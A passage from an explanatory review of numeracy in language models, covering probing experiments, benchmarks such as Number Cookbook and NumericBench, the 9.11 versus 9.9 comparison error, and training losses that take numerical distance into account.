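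Patching experiments by Zhu and colleagues also showed that models store values they do not use. At the second digit of 9999, a probe can read the value of the digits so far (99). But when they copied the state at that position into 5678 + 1234, the answer became 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the model had used only the digit 9. The probes could also read a number's value at every later token in the question, but changing the states at those tokens had almost no effect except at the last one, where the model prepares its answer.

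Cacioli found a similar gap between layers. In Llama, pushing the hidden state along the magnitude direction at layer 5 changed comparisons 4.1 times as much as pushing it in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Even at layer 5, the push moved the model's probabilities by only 2.8 percentage points. In Mistral, the ratios for an early and a late layer were much closer, at 2.9 and 2.3. A late layer might also use magnitude in a way that a push in a single direction would not reveal.

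Errors in number embeddings can cause wrong answers. Kadlčík and colleagues' probe misread four numbers in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 was in the range of their addition test, where it appeared in 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the errors. Adjusting the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. In subtraction, the misread numbers were no more common among the errors than among the problems.

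Štefánik and colleagues took problems that models had got wrong and shifted the hidden states towards the wave pattern for the right answer. At best, this corrected 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The method only works if you already know the answer, but it shows that later layers can use a number represented in this form.

### Order without a number line

Language models order numbers by size, but in a weaker sense than a number line does. On a number line, one coordinate gives both the order and the exact value, equal differences have equal lengths everywhere, and the line continues past any number marked on it. In a model's internal representations, some directions and long-period waves rank numbers by size, and changing them changes the size of the answer. But the scale is compressed for large numbers and may not be continuous. In GPT-J, the position along the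 main direction rises steadily from 0 to 99 and then jumps at 100, as if three-digit numbers belonged to a different region.

In GPT-J, the vectors for two numbers generally lie further apart as the difference between the numbers grows, but numbers that differ by a multiple of 10 also have more similar vectors. Distance between vectors therefore doesn't correspond directly to distance between numbers. Whether the next layer treats 19 as close to 20 or to 29 depends on which features it uses.

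A model computes an exact value by combining the approximate size of a number with its remainders. It may therefore put almost all its probability on answers ending in 8, but split that probability among 98, 108 and 118.

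## 2024 to 2026: benchmarks of elementary number skills

Probes show what a model's vectors contain, but chatbot users see only the model's answers. Many mathematics tests reveal little about how well models handle numbers because they also test several other skills.

In one problem from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. A model has to work out that it should halve 48 and add the two amounts, and then calculate 24 and 72. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the method or the arithmetic was wrong, and a right answer is weak evidence of number skills because the numbers are so easy. As Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Number Cookbook*, exam writers often choose whole numbers so that they can test whether students understand the method.

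Weak arithmetic can also look like weak reasoning. GSM-Symbolic (2024) puts new numbers into GSM8K problems. Models do worse on the new versions, which some researchers took as a sign that the models had memorised solutions. However, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found that the new versions contain larger numbers. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, larger numbers lowered the odds of a right answer by 24% to 34% when the model solved problems in ordinary language. Larger numbers made no significant difference when the prompt asked for code, presumably because the code then did the arithmetic.

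### Number Cookbook

To test number skills without word problems, Yang and colleagues combined 17 tasks from Chinese school curricula with four number formats (whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation). They dropped combinations that make no sense, such as finding the third digit of a fraction, and others that were too complex or redundant, which left 41 combinations.

| Skill | Example | Answer |
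|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3/8 + 2/5 | 31/40 |
| Arithmetic | Remainder of 845 ÷ 152 | 85 |
| Comparison | Larger of 8.15 × 10^64 and 1.063 × 10^73 | 1.063 × 10^73 |
| Digits | Larger digit at each position of 50194 and 14283 | 54294 |
| Digits | How often 2 occurs in 27422 | 3 |
| Conversion | 50194 to three significant figures | 5.02 × 10^4 |

The numbers had up to 20 digits in the harder tasks and up to 100 in the easier ones. Yang and colleagues prompted the models to give only the answer. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly, but they also measured how many of its digits were right and how far off its length was.

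The best models of 2024 did well on common tasks with short numbers. The table shows approximate scores for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Digits | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–14 | 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding whole numbers | nearly 100% | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| Adding decimals | 90% | 60% | 15% | under 5% |

With fractions and scientific notation, average accuracy was below 20% even for the shortest numbers. Tasks about digits were also hard. When GPT-4o had to name the digit at a given position in one of the longest numbers, it was right 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

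Models were better at comparing two whole numbers of equal length that began with the same digits than at comparing numbers that often differed in length. People would find the second task easier, because the longer number is larger. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models compare digit by digit and have trouble using length. This explanation fits the models' low scores on counting the digits in a number.

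Some comparison scores understate what the models could do. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B found the larger of two decimals in the shortest length range 68% of the time, but it was right every time when the prompt included five worked examples. Models also had to reproduce the larger number exactly. On numbers in scientific notation with about 40 digits, GPT-4o scored 36% to 46%. Picking one of the two numbers at random and copying it correctly would score 50%, so some of its errors were probably copying mistakes.

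Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a mixture of all the tasks. It then matched or outperformed GPT-4o on several of them, including comparing numbers and adding decimals. They concluded that for many tasks the main problem was too little variety in the training data, rather than the model's capacity. The training helped little with tasks about digits. Changing how this model split or wrote numbers worsened its performance, although some of these changes had helped small models trained from scratch.

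### NumericBench

In *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested number skills on longer and messier data. Their benchmark, NumericBench, covers six abilities: recognising numbers, arithmetic, finding a value, comparing values, summarising them and continuing a sequence. The data include number lists, share prices and weather records.

The table shows accuracy in early 2025 on the number lists and sequences. Each question had eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%.

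| Example question | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the position of the first −3095 in the list? | 42% | 47% | 100% |
| Which position between 20 and 80 holds the smallest number? | 31% | 27% | 100% |
| What is the average position of the 30 largest numbers? | 12% | 22% | 100% |
| What is the next number in the sequence? | 15% | 16% | 53% |

These scores measure more than numeracy. The number lists averaged about 3,700 tokens, and the share-price and weather records about 27,500. To answer the second question, a model has to find the smallest number in a long list and then count its position. A model that finds the right number but miscounts still gets the answer wrong. Most models also did worse when Li and colleagues added columns to the share-price and weather records that had no bearing on the comparison.

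Another task was to count the numbers in a string of letters and digits. For example, "effV2x98o7Lo" contains three: 2, 98 and 7. GPT-4o was right 18% of the time for strings of 50 characters and 4% for strings of 200. The other four models scored between 3% and 13% on the shorter strings. This task requires a model to identify where each number begins and ends, but not to interpret its size.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to models treating numbers "as discrete tokens", but they did not test this by changing the tokenizer. They also left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because these were expensive to run or unavailable.

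### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

The best-known example of poor numeracy is a model's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or 9.8. As decimals, 9.11 is smaller, because 0.11 is less than 0.8. But in other kinds of text, 9.11 often comes after 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, section 9.11 of a manual comes after section 9.9, and 11 September, written 9/11 in the US, comes after 9 September. A question such as "Which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11?" can therefore be read in more than one way.

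Competition between these readings is a plausible cause, but *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey from August 2026, attributes the mistake to tokenization. If a tokenizer splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", the model may compare the token "11" with the token "9". Ni did not test this explanation, and it cannot fully account for the mistake, because models that read one digit at a time, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, also make it. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which Qwen2.5-7B gets the comparison of 9.11 and 9.8 wrong despite reasoning step by step. It correctly notes that the whole-number parts are equal, then states that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

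Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the mistake in Llama 3.1 8B. The model always got the question wrong when the prompt labeled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", and always got it right when the prompt ended with "Answer:". Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, so the repetitions add almost no information, and the results for other pairs are more useful.

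| Numbers | Plain prompt | Prompt with "Q:" and "A:" |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong |

Llama's tokenizer splits 8.7 and 8.12 in the same way as 9.8 and 9.11, and version 8.12 would also come after version 8.7, so neither tokenization nor version numbering alone explains the difference between these pairs. The fame of the date 9/11 might contribute to one failure, but probably not to the one with 10.11.

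Sandoval also copied layer 10's attention output from the plain prompt into the prompt with "Q:" and "A:". This corrected the answer for 9.8 and 9.11, and copying in the other direction introduced the mistake. The experiment is evidence that the prompt's form affects the answer through this layer, at least for this pair. Sandoval writes that the correction worked for 80% of the tested pairs, but the results show the mistake in only two of the five pairs, and the correction worked for only one of those.

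An attention layer has several parallel parts, called heads. Sandoval reports that copying any eight even-numbered heads was enough, while copying odd-numbered heads never worked. This would be very strange, because the heads' numbering has no special meaning in this kind of network. Other researchers would need to reproduce the result before anyone relied on it.

### Eight models on nine tasks

One famous question is not enough to measure how often models get comparisons wrong. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2025 on nine tasks, with 500 problems per task. The problems came from the test set used in the BitTokens experiments and had numbers of up to 15 significant digits. In many of the comparison problems, the listed numbers began with the same digits, so the models could not simply compare lengths or first digits.

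The three comparison tasks were finding the smallest or largest number in a list, sorting a list, and choosing the range that contains a number. The other tasks were addition (including subtraction), multiplication, division, powers, averages and standard deviation (how spread out a set of numbers is). The prompts told the models not to use a calculator or write code. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether proprietary models obeyed, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

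The table shows exact answers for four of the models, with reasoning at its maximum or minimum. For arithmetic, an exact answer had to be correct to 15 significant digits.

| Model and reasoning | Sorting | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Standard deviation | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 100% | 98% | 98% | 91% | 34% | 8,749 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 98% | 77% | 14% | 7% | 4% | 21 |
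| gpt-oss-120b, high | 99% | 89% | 87% | 45% | 13% | 1,820 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high | 100% | 91% | 42% | 48% | 9% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 100% | 82% | 21% | 22% | 4% | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, on | 100% | 92% | 64% | 54% | 11% | 6,921 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, off | 100% | 75% | 20% | 16% | 3% | 12 |

All eight models scored at least 96% on sorting a list and finding its smallest or largest number, even without reasoning. A few had more trouble choosing a range. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 81% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 76%. Both were much better at sorting, so comparing the numbers was probably not the problem. Choosing a range also requires the model to match the right range to a letter.

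An exact match treats an answer that is wrong in the last digit the same as a wild guess, so Kreitner and colleagues also used a score for the number of correct leading digits. For a true answer $y$ and a model's answer $\hat y$, they first calculate the relative error

$$e = \frac{|\hat y-y|}{|y|+|\hat y|}$$

and then the score

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{-\log_{10} e}{15}\right)$$

An exact answer scores 1. Each additional correct digit makes the error about ten times smaller and adds 1/15 to the score, so three correct digits give roughly 0.2. For example, 347 × 231 is 80,157. If a model answers 80,150, it has about four correct digits, a relative error of 0.000044 and a score of 0.29.

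This score shows that many wrong answers are good approximations of the product. DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning had an average multiplication score of 0.385. Exact answers made up 20% of the total and contributed 0.202 to that average, so the other 80% must have averaged 0.23, or between three and four correct digits.

Kreitner and colleagues write that models use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation. Many of their results fall in that range. GPT-5, for example, used 19,709 tokens to calculate a standard deviation and 28,086 to calculate a power. But gpt-oss-120b used only 1,820 tokens for a multiplication and was more accurate than every model except GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 13,698 tokens and got 28% right, so longer reasoning does not guarantee a better answer.

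Even with reasoning, most models rarely calculated a standard deviation exactly. Some of the errors may have occurred because the question does not specify whether to divide by the number of values or by one less, and both are common.

### Do leading models still fail at simple comparisons?

In the August 2026 survey, Ni writes that comparisons, large additions and basic fractions "routinely produce incorrect results across frontier models". This seems to contradict Kreitner and colleagues' results on comparisons, but the two rely on different evidence.

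Ni's main example of a failed comparison is 9.11 and 9.9. Much of the evidence in the survey comes from *Number Cookbook* and other papers from 2024 and 2025, which tested older models, many of which had to answer without reasoning. Ni also ran new tests with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. The table shows exact answers on the tasks from *Number Cookbook*. Ni calls the two groups of numbers "in-domain" and "out-of-domain", although nobody outside the companies knows exactly which numbers were in these models' training data.

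| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 50% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 93% | 63% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86% | 85% |

These averages include arithmetic, fractions and digit tasks, so they are not evidence that models fail at simple comparisons. All models did better on the group of tasks that included comparison, rounding and conversion than on the group of arithmetic and digit operations. Ni also measured how long the numbers could get before accuracy on a task fell below 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 could compare much longer decimals than the other two, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers.

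The results support the narrower claim that leading models still made many mistakes with long numbers and less common tasks when they had little room to reason. "Routinely" is too strong for comparisons of numbers with up to 15 significant digits, for which Kreitner and colleagues' results are better evidence because they report these tasks separately.

Some of Ni's other scores probably reflect how the models answered rather than what they could calculate. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26% on GSM-Symbolic, although Ni notes that leading models score above 95% on the original GSM8K problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, but 86% when the problems had an extra clause, which should make them harder. Errors in how the models formatted their answers, or in how the test extracted them, could produce these scores.

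On NumericBench questions about lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 was right 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 34%, so not all leading models still had the difficulty with number lists that Li and colleagues found a year earlier, in 2025. Newer models have since replaced these models, and we can't infer from these scores how the models of late 2026 perform.

### Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?

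Language models are worse at comparing numbers when the numbers are in different notations. In a February 2026 study, Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models, including Mistral-7B, and two OpenAI models to compare pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Models could convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and compare 570 with 580, but many failed when they had to do both at once.

The dataset had 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits before the decimal point, split into 8,000 for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for the final test. Each prompt gave one solved example before the test question. Yuchi and colleagues compared the models' answers with the predictions of a linear probe applied to the hidden state at the end of the question. They then trained the models further on the same kind of question, with and without an additional loss that favored hidden states from which a probe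 could predict the correct comparison.

| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after training | Answers after training with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53% | 94% | 88% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58% | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 97% | 84% | 95% |
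| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Average | 57% | 96% | 92% | 95% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions correctly and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini answered 92%, so the problem was much less serious in these models. Nobody outside OpenAI can train a probe on these models' hidden states.

The comparison between answers and probes is uneven, because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled examples while the model saw only one before it answered. When the models also trained on the 8,000 examples, the average gap between answers and probes shrank from 39 percentage points to 5. The results are good evidence that the hidden states contained the information needed for a right answer, and they suggest that the models mostly lacked practice in using it for this task.

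Like Mistral, Llama-2 almost always named the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 always named the first instead. They explain that both models copied the position of the right answer in the example. But the examples printed in the paper have the right answer first, so either the explanation or the printed examples must be wrong. Five examples with the answer in alternating positions removed the preference in both models, and all models improved with more examples.

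Numbers that differed by less than about 7% remained difficult. The small models did no better than guessing on them, even with five examples, while the two GPT models were right 75% to 85% of the time.

### What the probes could read

Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to predict the size of each number on a logarithmic scale. In Mistral's best layer, the typical error was 2.3%. A single probe worked for both notations if its training data included both. Probes trained on only one notation did much worse on the other. The $R^2$ was 0.56 when a probe trained on ordinary numerals was tested on scientific notation, and 0.34 in the reverse case. The vectors therefore contain a magnitude that both notations share, but a probe trained on one notation mostly learns a pattern specific to that notation.

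On numbers from real scientific papers, the typical error rose to 19% and $R^2$ was only 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles, such as measurements and equation numbers, might need different probes.

Errors of a few per cent in predicted size are too large for comparing numbers that are nearly equal. For four of the seven models, a probe trained to read the comparison directly did much better on such pairs than subtracting one predicted size from the other. These models had probably computed the comparison internally but did not output the result.

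The extra probe loss improved the average from 91.6% to 94.8%. Most of the gain came from three models, and Llama-3.1 became slightly worse. The improvement does not prove that a model uses the magnitude the probes found, because training with the extra loss can also change other parts of the network. All the questions used the same template and only positive exponents, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to ordinary scientific writing.

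### Detecting errors before the answer

A similar gap appears in addition. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with sums such as 327 + 471. They selected 800 sums so that the model got about half wrong. They trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

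In the last layers, one probe predicted the first digit the model would write with about 92% accuracy. Another predicted the first digit of the correct answer with over 90% accuracy, although half of the model's own answers were wrong. When the two probes disagreed, the model was probably about to make a mistake. Error detectors based on this disagreement, or trained directly to recognise mistakes, were usually more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

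The second probe may have done the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could already read nearly every digit of the two numbers. A probe for the answer did poorly there and became accurate only in later layers. This makes it less likely that the probe did all of the addition, although later layers might hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model probably has partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probe learns to refine.

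The detectors also worked on word problems from GSM8K that needed only addition. Gemma wrote each step as an equation, and detectors trained on plain sums recognised errors in these steps more than 80% of the time. Asking the model to redo the steps they flagged corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without making any correct ones wrong. A calculator would be a simpler and more reliable check for equations like these, but the experiment shows that the model's errors can often be detected before it writes them.

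### What reasoning and calculators change

A wrong answer shows that a model failed with a particular prompt and amount of room to work. To find out why, researchers have to change one thing at a time. If more examples fix the answer, as they did for Qwen2-7B on decimals, the model could already do the task, but the original prompt hadn't made clear what to do or how to answer. If the first few digits are right, the model probably estimated the size of the answer but couldn't calculate it exactly. If a probe can read the right answer from the model's hidden states, the failure lies at least partly in how the model uses its information. In every case, the wrong answer is still a problem for users, who can't see the hidden states.

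Reasoning helps with calculation because the model can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Yang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B either to answer immediately or to follow a written procedure for each task.

| Task | Immediate answer | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Adding decimals, 6 digits | 79% | 100% |
| Multiplying fractions, 3 digits | 20% | 88% |
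| Finding a remainder, 6 digits | 8% | 67% |

The procedure took about 17 times as long per question. It also needed so much text that multiplying fractions with four digits exceeded the limit of 2,000 tokens.

Ni's results for Gemini 3 show a similar trade-off in a much larger model. High reasoning raised accuracy on longer numbers from 63% to 85% but lowered it on shorter ones from 93% to 86%, and it used 21 times as many tokens as minimal reasoning. The minimal setting was probably not a pure test of immediate answers, because the model may have written some of its working in its visible answers. These averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 in the high setting.

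A calculator or a short program removes most arithmetic errors with little computation, and many chatbots can use one. The model still has to identify when a calculation is needed, choose the right operation and copy the numbers correctly. Kreitner and colleagues also object that calling a tool takes time and that the model cannot use it for intermediate results within its layers. For a single long multiplication, these disadvantages are small compared with generating thousands of tokens of reasoning. They matter more when a model has to take many rough quantities into account as it processes text, or estimate a number that no formula in the question provides.

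## 2024 to 2026: training and decoding that take numerical distance into account

A calculator can't help a model that has to estimate tomorrow's temperature or how many stars a customer will give a product. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tried to improve such estimates, and often exact answers too, by changing either the training loss or the way a model turns its probabilities into a single number.

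### One digit at a time

Suppose a model with single-digit tokens has to learn to write 400. During training it receives the correct digits so far and predicts the next one, so the loss for the whole number is

$$L = -\ln p(4) - \ln p(0\mid 4) - \ln p(0\mid 40) - \ln p(\text{end}\mid 400)$$

The model has to predict the "4" before it writes the rest of the number, and the first term does not depend on whether that digit will stand for 4, 40 or 400.

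After training, the model predicts each digit from the digits it has already generated, instead of from the correct ones. If it starts with a 3, it can still get close to the correct number by continuing with 99. This training example gives the model no practice at that, because the example contains only the correct beginning.

### Number Token Loss

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, proposed an additional loss for tokens that stand for numbers. It comes in two forms. If the correct digit is $y$ and the model gives each digit $d$ the probability $p(d)$, they are

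$$W = \sum_d p(d)\,|d-y|, \qquad S = \Big(y-\sum_d p(d)\,d\Big)^2$$

The Wasserstein form, $W$, is the average distance between the model's digit and the correct one. The squared form, $S$, averages the model's digits before comparing them with the correct one. Training adds one of these forms, multiplied by 0.3, to the usual cross-entropy loss.

The table shows both forms applied to the two models from the first section, which had the same cross-entropy, and to a third model. The correct digit is 4.

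| Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Wasserstein form | Squared form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on 4, 0.7 on 5 | 1.20 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 on 4, 0.7 on 9 | 1.20 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| 0.5 on 3, 0.5 on 5 | infinite | 1 | 0 |

When the correct digit is 4, both forms penalize a 9 more than a 5. But the squared form is zero for a model that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5, because they average 4, even though the model never writes 4. Zausinger and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein form for this reason, although the cross-entropy term would also correct such a model.

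The squared form has an advantage when the same text can continue in different ways. Suppose the next digit is 9 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%. If $m$ is the average of the model's digits, the expected squared form is

$$E\,(Y-m)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E\,Y-m)^2$$

This is as low as possible when the model gives the true probabilities, so it doesn't conflict with cross-entropy. The Wasserstein form is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 9. With the usual weight of 0.3, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives 9 a probability of 84% instead of 70%, so the Wasserstein form makes a model more certain than the data justify.

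A T5 model with 220 million parameters answered 75% of a large set of mathematics questions exactly right when trained with the Wasserstein form of the loss, compared with 72% for the squared form and 64% for cross-entropy alone. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a T5 model with 3 billion parameters rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. A small T5's typical error in predicting how funny people would find a joke fell from 2.01 to 1.81, which is about the same error as with a separate output for real numbers.

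Some of the gain in arithmetic may come from the tokenizer. In an experiment with the small T5, accuracy on questions harder than those in training was 5% with cross-entropy and 10% with the Wasserstein form of the new loss. But the 5% matches the result for T5's ordinary tokenizer in another of the paper's comparisons, where cross-entropy with single-digit tokens reached 9%. When both losses are compared using single-digit tokens, the new loss therefore added only one point. It made this model slightly worse on questions like those in training. The result on jokes does not have this problem, because single-digit tokens alone did not reduce the error.

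### Why digit distances do not add up

Suppose the correct answer is 400. Compared digit by digit, 399 is off by 1, 9 and 9, for a total of 19, while 500 is off by 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 1. Yet 399 is only 1 away from 400, and 500 is 100 away.

Giving more weight to the leading digits does not solve this. If the correct answer is 400, weights of 100, 10 and 1 give a total distance of 199 for 399 but only 100 for 500. The weighted digit differences between 399 and 400 are −100, +90 and +9, which would sum to −1 if their signs were kept, but the total distance adds their absolute values.

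(The 9s would not actually count against the model in training, because it would receive the correct "4" before predicting the second digit. But a first digit of 3 would still cost as much as a 5, even if the model would have gone on to write 399.)

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, found an effect of this kind when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics. Number Token Loss reduced the average digit error at every place from ones to ten thousands, but the error of the complete numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.72 to 0.78.

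Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, therefore put the whole number together during training. They take the most probable digit at each place, multiply the digits by 100, 10 and 1, and add them up. Small changes in the probabilities usually don't change which digit is most probable, so training would have nothing to follow. They get around this with a smooth approximation. The loss then compares the resulting number $X$ with the correct number $Y$:

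$$\frac{|X-Y|}{\max(X,Y)} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{\max(X,Y)}{\min(X,Y)}$$

If the correct number is 400, both terms are 0.0025 for a prediction of 399. They are 0.20 and 0.22 for a prediction of 500. The full loss also includes a Wasserstein distance for each digit, with more weight on the leading digits.

Fei and colleagues tested the loss on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Arithmetic accuracy rose by at most 2.6 percentage points, from 44.3% to 46.9% for Baichuan2, and did not change for Llama 3. The gains were larger on the task of reading the time from pictures of clocks. The 6-billion-parameter Yi-VL improved from 76% to 87%, and its average error fell from 57 minutes to 27.

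### Digit Entropy Loss leaves distance out

Zheng and colleagues responded to the problems with digit distances by dropping distance altogether. They argue that digits often serve as symbols, as in dates and addresses, and that the digits' vectors in language models follow numerical order only weakly. Their Digit Entropy Loss adds this penalty to cross-entropy:

$$u\sum_d p(d)\,\ell_d, \qquad \ell_d = \begin{cases} -\ln s_d & \text{if } d \text{ is correct}\\ -\ln(1-s_d) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

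Here $s_d$ is a separate estimate, computed from the digit's score, of whether $d$ is the right digit. The penalty on a wrong digit weakens as the model becomes more confident that the digit is wrong, while the Wasserstein form pushes against it with constant force. The weight $u$ is 1 for ones, 3 for tens, 5 for hundreds and 0.98 for tenths, so tenths count almost as much as ones.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

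| | Cross-entropy | Number Token Loss | Digit Entropy Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 45.2% | 47.4% | 49.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2% | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3% | 68.8% | 70.6% |

Without the place weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.1%. Adding the distances from Number Token Loss lowered the score to 54.3%. These benchmarks give no credit for near misses, so they are not a good test of whether distance helps with estimates. Digit Entropy Loss also reduced the error of whole numbers on GSM8K from 0.72 to 0.63, but part of the reduction must come from the increase in exact answers.

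The losses also had different effects on how widely the model spread probability across digits, as measured by entropy. Cross-entropy training left an average digit entropy of about 0.1, and Number Token Loss reduced it much further. DIST²Loss, which trains the model to give some probability to digits near the correct one, raised the entropy to more than 1.

### A similarity for every pair of digits

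Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, kept distance but made its effect level off. Their loss uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. It gives every pair of digits a similarity

$$K_{ij} = e^{-(i-j)^2/8}$$

which is 0.88 for neighbouring digits and 0.04 for 4 and 9. Let $r_i$ be the model's probability for digit $i$ minus the correct value, which is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. The MMD term is

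$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,r_i\,r_j$$

If the correct digit is 4, assigning a probability of 0.7 to 5 gives a loss of 0.12, while assigning 0.7 to 9 gives 0.94. Splitting the probability equally between 3 and 5 gives 0.04, so this loss penalizes wrong digits that average to the correct one only slightly more than the squared form does. The expected loss is lowest at the true probabilities because the loss is quadratic in $r$.

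A second term penalises large differences in $r$ between neighbouring digits. It partly counteracts the first term, because a wrong digit next to the correct one creates the largest differences. With both terms at their default weights, the scores for 5 and 9 are 0.67 and 1.29.

Zuo and colleagues compared the losses on GSM8K:

| | Digits per token | Cross-entropy | Number Token Loss | Fei and colleagues | MMD loss |
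|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | one | 29.3% | 30.3% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | one | 55.0% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | up to three | 67.8% | 64.1% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | up to three | 55.7% | 48.1% | 56.6% | 57.7% |

Number Token Loss harmed both models that have multi-digit tokens. If the right token is 4, a probability of 0.1% on the token 999 adds almost 1 to the Wasserstein form of the loss, while a probability of 70% on the token 5 adds 0.7. Zausinger and colleagues had warned about this and recommended single-digit tokens. The MMD loss avoids the problem because all distances above about 6 count nearly the same.

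The MMD loss added 2% to 3% to the training time, while the loss from Fei and colleagues nearly tripled it for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In other tests on models with up to 11 billion parameters, the MMD loss raised one model's accuracy at reading clocks from 82% to 98%. It improved answers about charts by at most 1.6 points.

To check whether distance itself mattered, Zuo and colleagues shuffled the values of the digits, so that 3 might count as close to 8, and trained with the MMD term alone.

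| | Cross-entropy | MMD, shuffled values | MMD, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock reading | 46.4% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| GSM8K | 55.0% | 56.2% | 57.2% |

Using the true distances between numbers gave the best results on all five datasets tested. But with wrong distances, almost all of the gain remained on clocks and more than half remained on GSM8K. Much of the benefit may come from giving number tokens more weight in training, which would also explain how Digit Entropy Loss can succeed without using distance.

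### The case for plain cross-entropy

Song and Bahri argue that a model can learn numerical distributions without a distance term. Each binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 halves the interval where the number can lie, so a model that generates these digits learns a series of increasingly fine histograms.

This also reduces the data the model needs. An ordinary histogram model has to learn how its bins relate, whereas a digit model trained on the value 0.437 also learns something about every other number that begins with 0.4.

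In their experiments, a network turned a table row into a vector, and a very small Transformer wrote the answer as digits. With up to 10,000 training examples per dataset, writing digits was more accurate than predicting a single real value on most datasets, and more accurate than predicting a histogram on the vast majority. They expected writing digits to do poorly with only about ten examples, but predicting a real value was sometimes worse even then because its training was unstable.

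They also measured how much probability the models gave to the true values. For comparison, they used a mixture of bell curves whose centres and widths the network could adjust, unlike the fixed curves from 2018. The table shows results for two of their datasets, and lower is better.

| | Mixture of bell curves | Histogram | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| Bike rentals | 4.59 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

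The mixture was sometimes best and sometimes very poor, while the digit models did reasonably well on every dataset in the main comparison.

Later results from a competing method support this case. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen and colleagues trained similar digit models on 100 datasets. The typical error was 0.533 with cross-entropy and 0.531 after further training with the Wasserstein form, so taking distance into account made almost no difference. All these models wrote only the number. Song and Bahri leave open how well the approach works when a model must also write text around its answer.

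### Choosing one number

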